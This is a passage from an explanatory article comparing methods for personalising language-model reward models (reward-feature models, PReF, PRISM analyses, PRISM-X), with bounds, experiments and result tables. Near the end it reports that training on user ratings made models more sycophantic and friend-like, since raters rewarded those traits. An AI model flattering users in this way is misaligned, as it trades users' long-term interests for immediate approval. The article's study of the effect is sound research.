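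When a new user arrives, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights to a few of their choices. This is logistic regression, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The user doesn't have to describe the features or explain why they preferred a response.

#### More raters or more answers

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error across the whole population. Suppose m raters each answer n questions, and scale the error to lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

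(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within measures how much the error varies across questions for a typical user, and V_between measures how much the average error varies across users. Collecting more answers per rater shrinks only the V_within term. The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05, using invented variances of 0.04 within users and 0.01 between users.

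| Raters | Answers from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.150 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

A thousand answers are therefore much more informative about the population if they come from a thousand people than from 20. But the bound limits only the gap between the two errors, so both could still be high. A single answer gives very little information about a rater's weights, so a developer would want several from each person.

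Another bound covers the model that training selects, and it grows slowly with the variety of models training can choose from. Separate weights for each user add variety but improve the best possible model only if users disagree, so a pooled model needs less data when all users agree.

#### Experiments with simulated users

To control how much users disagreed, the researchers created 13 simple features, including length, the share of vowels and the share of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each feature, with weights of +1 or −1, and never made a mistake. The model had to learn its own features from about 61,000 pairs of responses, which 60 simulated raters had judged. It then adapted to 500 new users. With 32 learned features, its accuracy depended on how many choices it saw from each:

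| Choices from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model that treated everyone alike was right 62.6 per cent of the time. The personalised model did worse than that with five choices or fewer, so a new user would be better off starting with average weights.

The researchers also froze the pooled model and refitted its final layer for each user. With 10 choices this reached only 62.9 per cent, so the pooled model's internal features were of little use for telling users apart. Pooling can itself cause a model to miss a feature. If half of all raters like bulleted lists and half dislike them, the average weight is zero, and learning to recognise lists would not improve a pooled model's predictions.

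GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both older language models, did no better than chance with 10 of the user's choices in the prompt. The task was a strange one for them because the user's choices depended on the vowels in a response, and few people judge responses that way.

In a more realistic test, existing reward models trained on real people's choices stood in for users. With 50 choices from a new "user", the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the pooled model in most cases. But the researchers kept only the examples on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, so these "users" disagreed more than they would in ordinary use.

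### Choosing questions for a new user

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) independently proposed the same weighted sum under the name PReF. The paper focuses on how to train it reliably and how to learn a new user's weights from few answers.

Joint training can fail because the features and weights multiply each other, so a poor starting point for one makes the other hard to learn. PReF arranges the data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few patterns that account for most of the table, and starts training from these. A penalty on large weights keeps the solution stable. Without either step, the results varied much more from one run to the next.

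For a new user, PReF asks about the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. If ΔΦ is the difference between the two responses' features, the uncertainty is proportional to

√(ΔΦᵀ H⁻¹ ΔΦ), where H = cI + Σ p(1 − p) ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ.

The sum covers the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability of choosing the first response, and c is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose there are two features, length and formality, and c = 1. The user has answered four questions in which the responses differed by 1 in length and not at all in formality, and p was 0.5 each time. Each answer added 0.25 to the length entry of H, raising it from 1 to 2, while the formality entry stayed at 1. Another question about length has an uncertainty of 0.71, and one about formality has an uncertainty of 1, so PReF generates two responses that differ in formality and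 asks the user to choose between them.

PReF needs 10 to 20 answers per user. In one test, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 answers, using more than six features brought little improvement.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each person compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned the weight that person gave each feature from the first 15 pairs. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was adapted to that person. The volunteers chose the adapted response 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57 to 77 per cent.

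This is encouraging evidence from real people, but the study did not include a version adapted to the average volunteer. If most volunteers preferred, for example, more detailed responses than GPT-4o gives by default, a single set of weights for everyone might have won nearly as often.

### What people say and what they reward

Asking users what they want would be simpler than learning it from their choices. PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, can be used to compare the two approaches. Its participants first rated how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. They then wrote prompts, saw up to four models respond to each opening prompt, and rated the responses from 1 to 100.

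Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these responses, rated by 1,396 people. They studied seven surveyed attributes: factuality, helpfulness, safety, creativity, fluency, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the person's values. They also computed 12 features from the text of each response. Seven were *text proxies*, simple measurements meant to stand in for the surveyed attributes. The other five, including length and formatting, measured things the survey had not asked about.

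For some of these features, the table shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase, comparing responses to the same prompt and holding the other features constant.

| Feature | In the survey? | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt (proxy for helpfulness) | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
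| Coherence (proxy for fluency) | Yes | +1.58 |
| Words of caution (proxy for safety) | Yes | +0.05 |

Which model wrote a response and where it appeared on the screen together explained 19.5 per cent of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven text proxies raised this to 22.6 per cent, and adding the five unsurveyed features instead raised it to 23.1 per cent. A reward model limited to the attributes in the survey would therefore lack features that predict ratings at least as well as the proxies do. It could also misattribute the influence of those missing features to the surveyed attributes, as the robot in the two-route example did, because people perceived longer responses as more factual.

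#### How the measurement changes the answer

People who said an attribute was important to them did not, on average, give its text proxy significantly more weight. But some proxies were crude. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a response was.

The researchers therefore also measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. On this measure, stated priorities did predict ratings. Each standard deviation of stated importance added 0.93 rating points to an attribute's weight, compared with 0.08 when the text proxies measured the attributes. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute. People's statements contained information that the proxies did not capture. But these perceptions describe a model's responses in general,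 so a reward model could not use them to choose between two responses from the same model.

People who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer responses gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict this. A request to "keep it short" therefore provides evidence about how a user weighs length that we would not get by asking how important factuality is to them.

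#### Predicting the next choice

Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information helped predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A pooled linear model, with the same weights for everyone, was right 65.8 per cent of the time.

| Change to the pooled linear model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
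| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add weights fitted to the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with the features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points is about one more correct prediction in every 770. Written feedback was the only kind of personal information that produced a gain distinguishable from zero, but the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The more flexible model combined many small decision trees and learned directly from pairs of responses. For a developer with data like these, improving the model of what people have in common is a better use of effort than fitting each person's weights.

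However, the researchers found stable differences between people in the weights on several features, especially length. On a common scale, the weight on length had an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal.

Those people are hard to identify because the median participant had only six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on average). In simulations with stable differences of the size they had found, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. Individual weights could therefore be real even if estimates from six conversations are useless for prediction.

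### Personalised models tested on the same people

For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of PRISM's participants returned in 2025 and each talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second received extra training on all the participants' old ratings, pooled together. The third, a personalised version, also learned a short code for each user, a weighted mixture of shared components, much like a set of weights on shared features. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

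| Model | Chosen after the first response | Average rating compared with unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training achieved about three quarters of the gain in ratings. The personalised model's remaining 1.5-point advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but when participants ranked the models after full conversations, they did not put it first significantly more often than the pooled model.

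Length again explained part of the result. An extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57, and both trained models wrote longer responses than the others. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the unmodified one, but the pooled model lost more of its advantage. Short responses also explained much of the poor result for descriptions in the prompt.

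Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rated responses with these traits higher. Months of flattery might leave a user worse off, but ratings given minutes after a conversation contain no evidence of that. A method that learns features only from such ratings therefore cannot find a feature for long-term effects on the user.

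### Why the reported gains differ

The gains in both PRISM studies are small compared with those reported for reward-feature models and PReF, partly because the baselines differ. The PReF volunteers compared adapted responses only with GPT-4o's defaults. If Kirk and colleagues had likewise compared their personalised model only with the unmodified one, they would have attributed 5.8 points to personalisation instead of 1.5.

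The re-analysis of PRISM probably missed some individual differences because it used crude text proxies. But the personalised model in PRISM-X learned from the ratings without those proxies, and its advantage over pooled training was still small.

The number of answers explains less than it seems to, because five other conversations with nearly four rated responses each provide about 13 independent comparisons, close to the 10 to 20 that PReF needs. PReF gets more from each answer because it chooses informative questions, whereas PRISM's participants wrote whatever prompts they liked. Personalising the reward also helps much more when users want opposite things, and users differed more sharply in the simulations. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users held fixed, opposite views on 13 features, while most PRISM participants seem to like longer responses, though to varying degrees.

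PReF also could not use PRISM unmodified, because PReF's training needs several people to judge the same pair of responses and each PRISM participant had written their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the participants and add judgements until each prompt had 50. On this version of the dataset, responses adapted with 10 answers per user beat unadapted ones 80 per cent of the time.

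Kirk and colleagues tested how well such simulated users match the people they imitate. Given each participant's profile, GPT-4o ranked the four models in nearly the same order as people did on average. But when it read a participant's four conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for comparing models across a population, but good results with them are weak evidence that a method has learned what a particular person wants.
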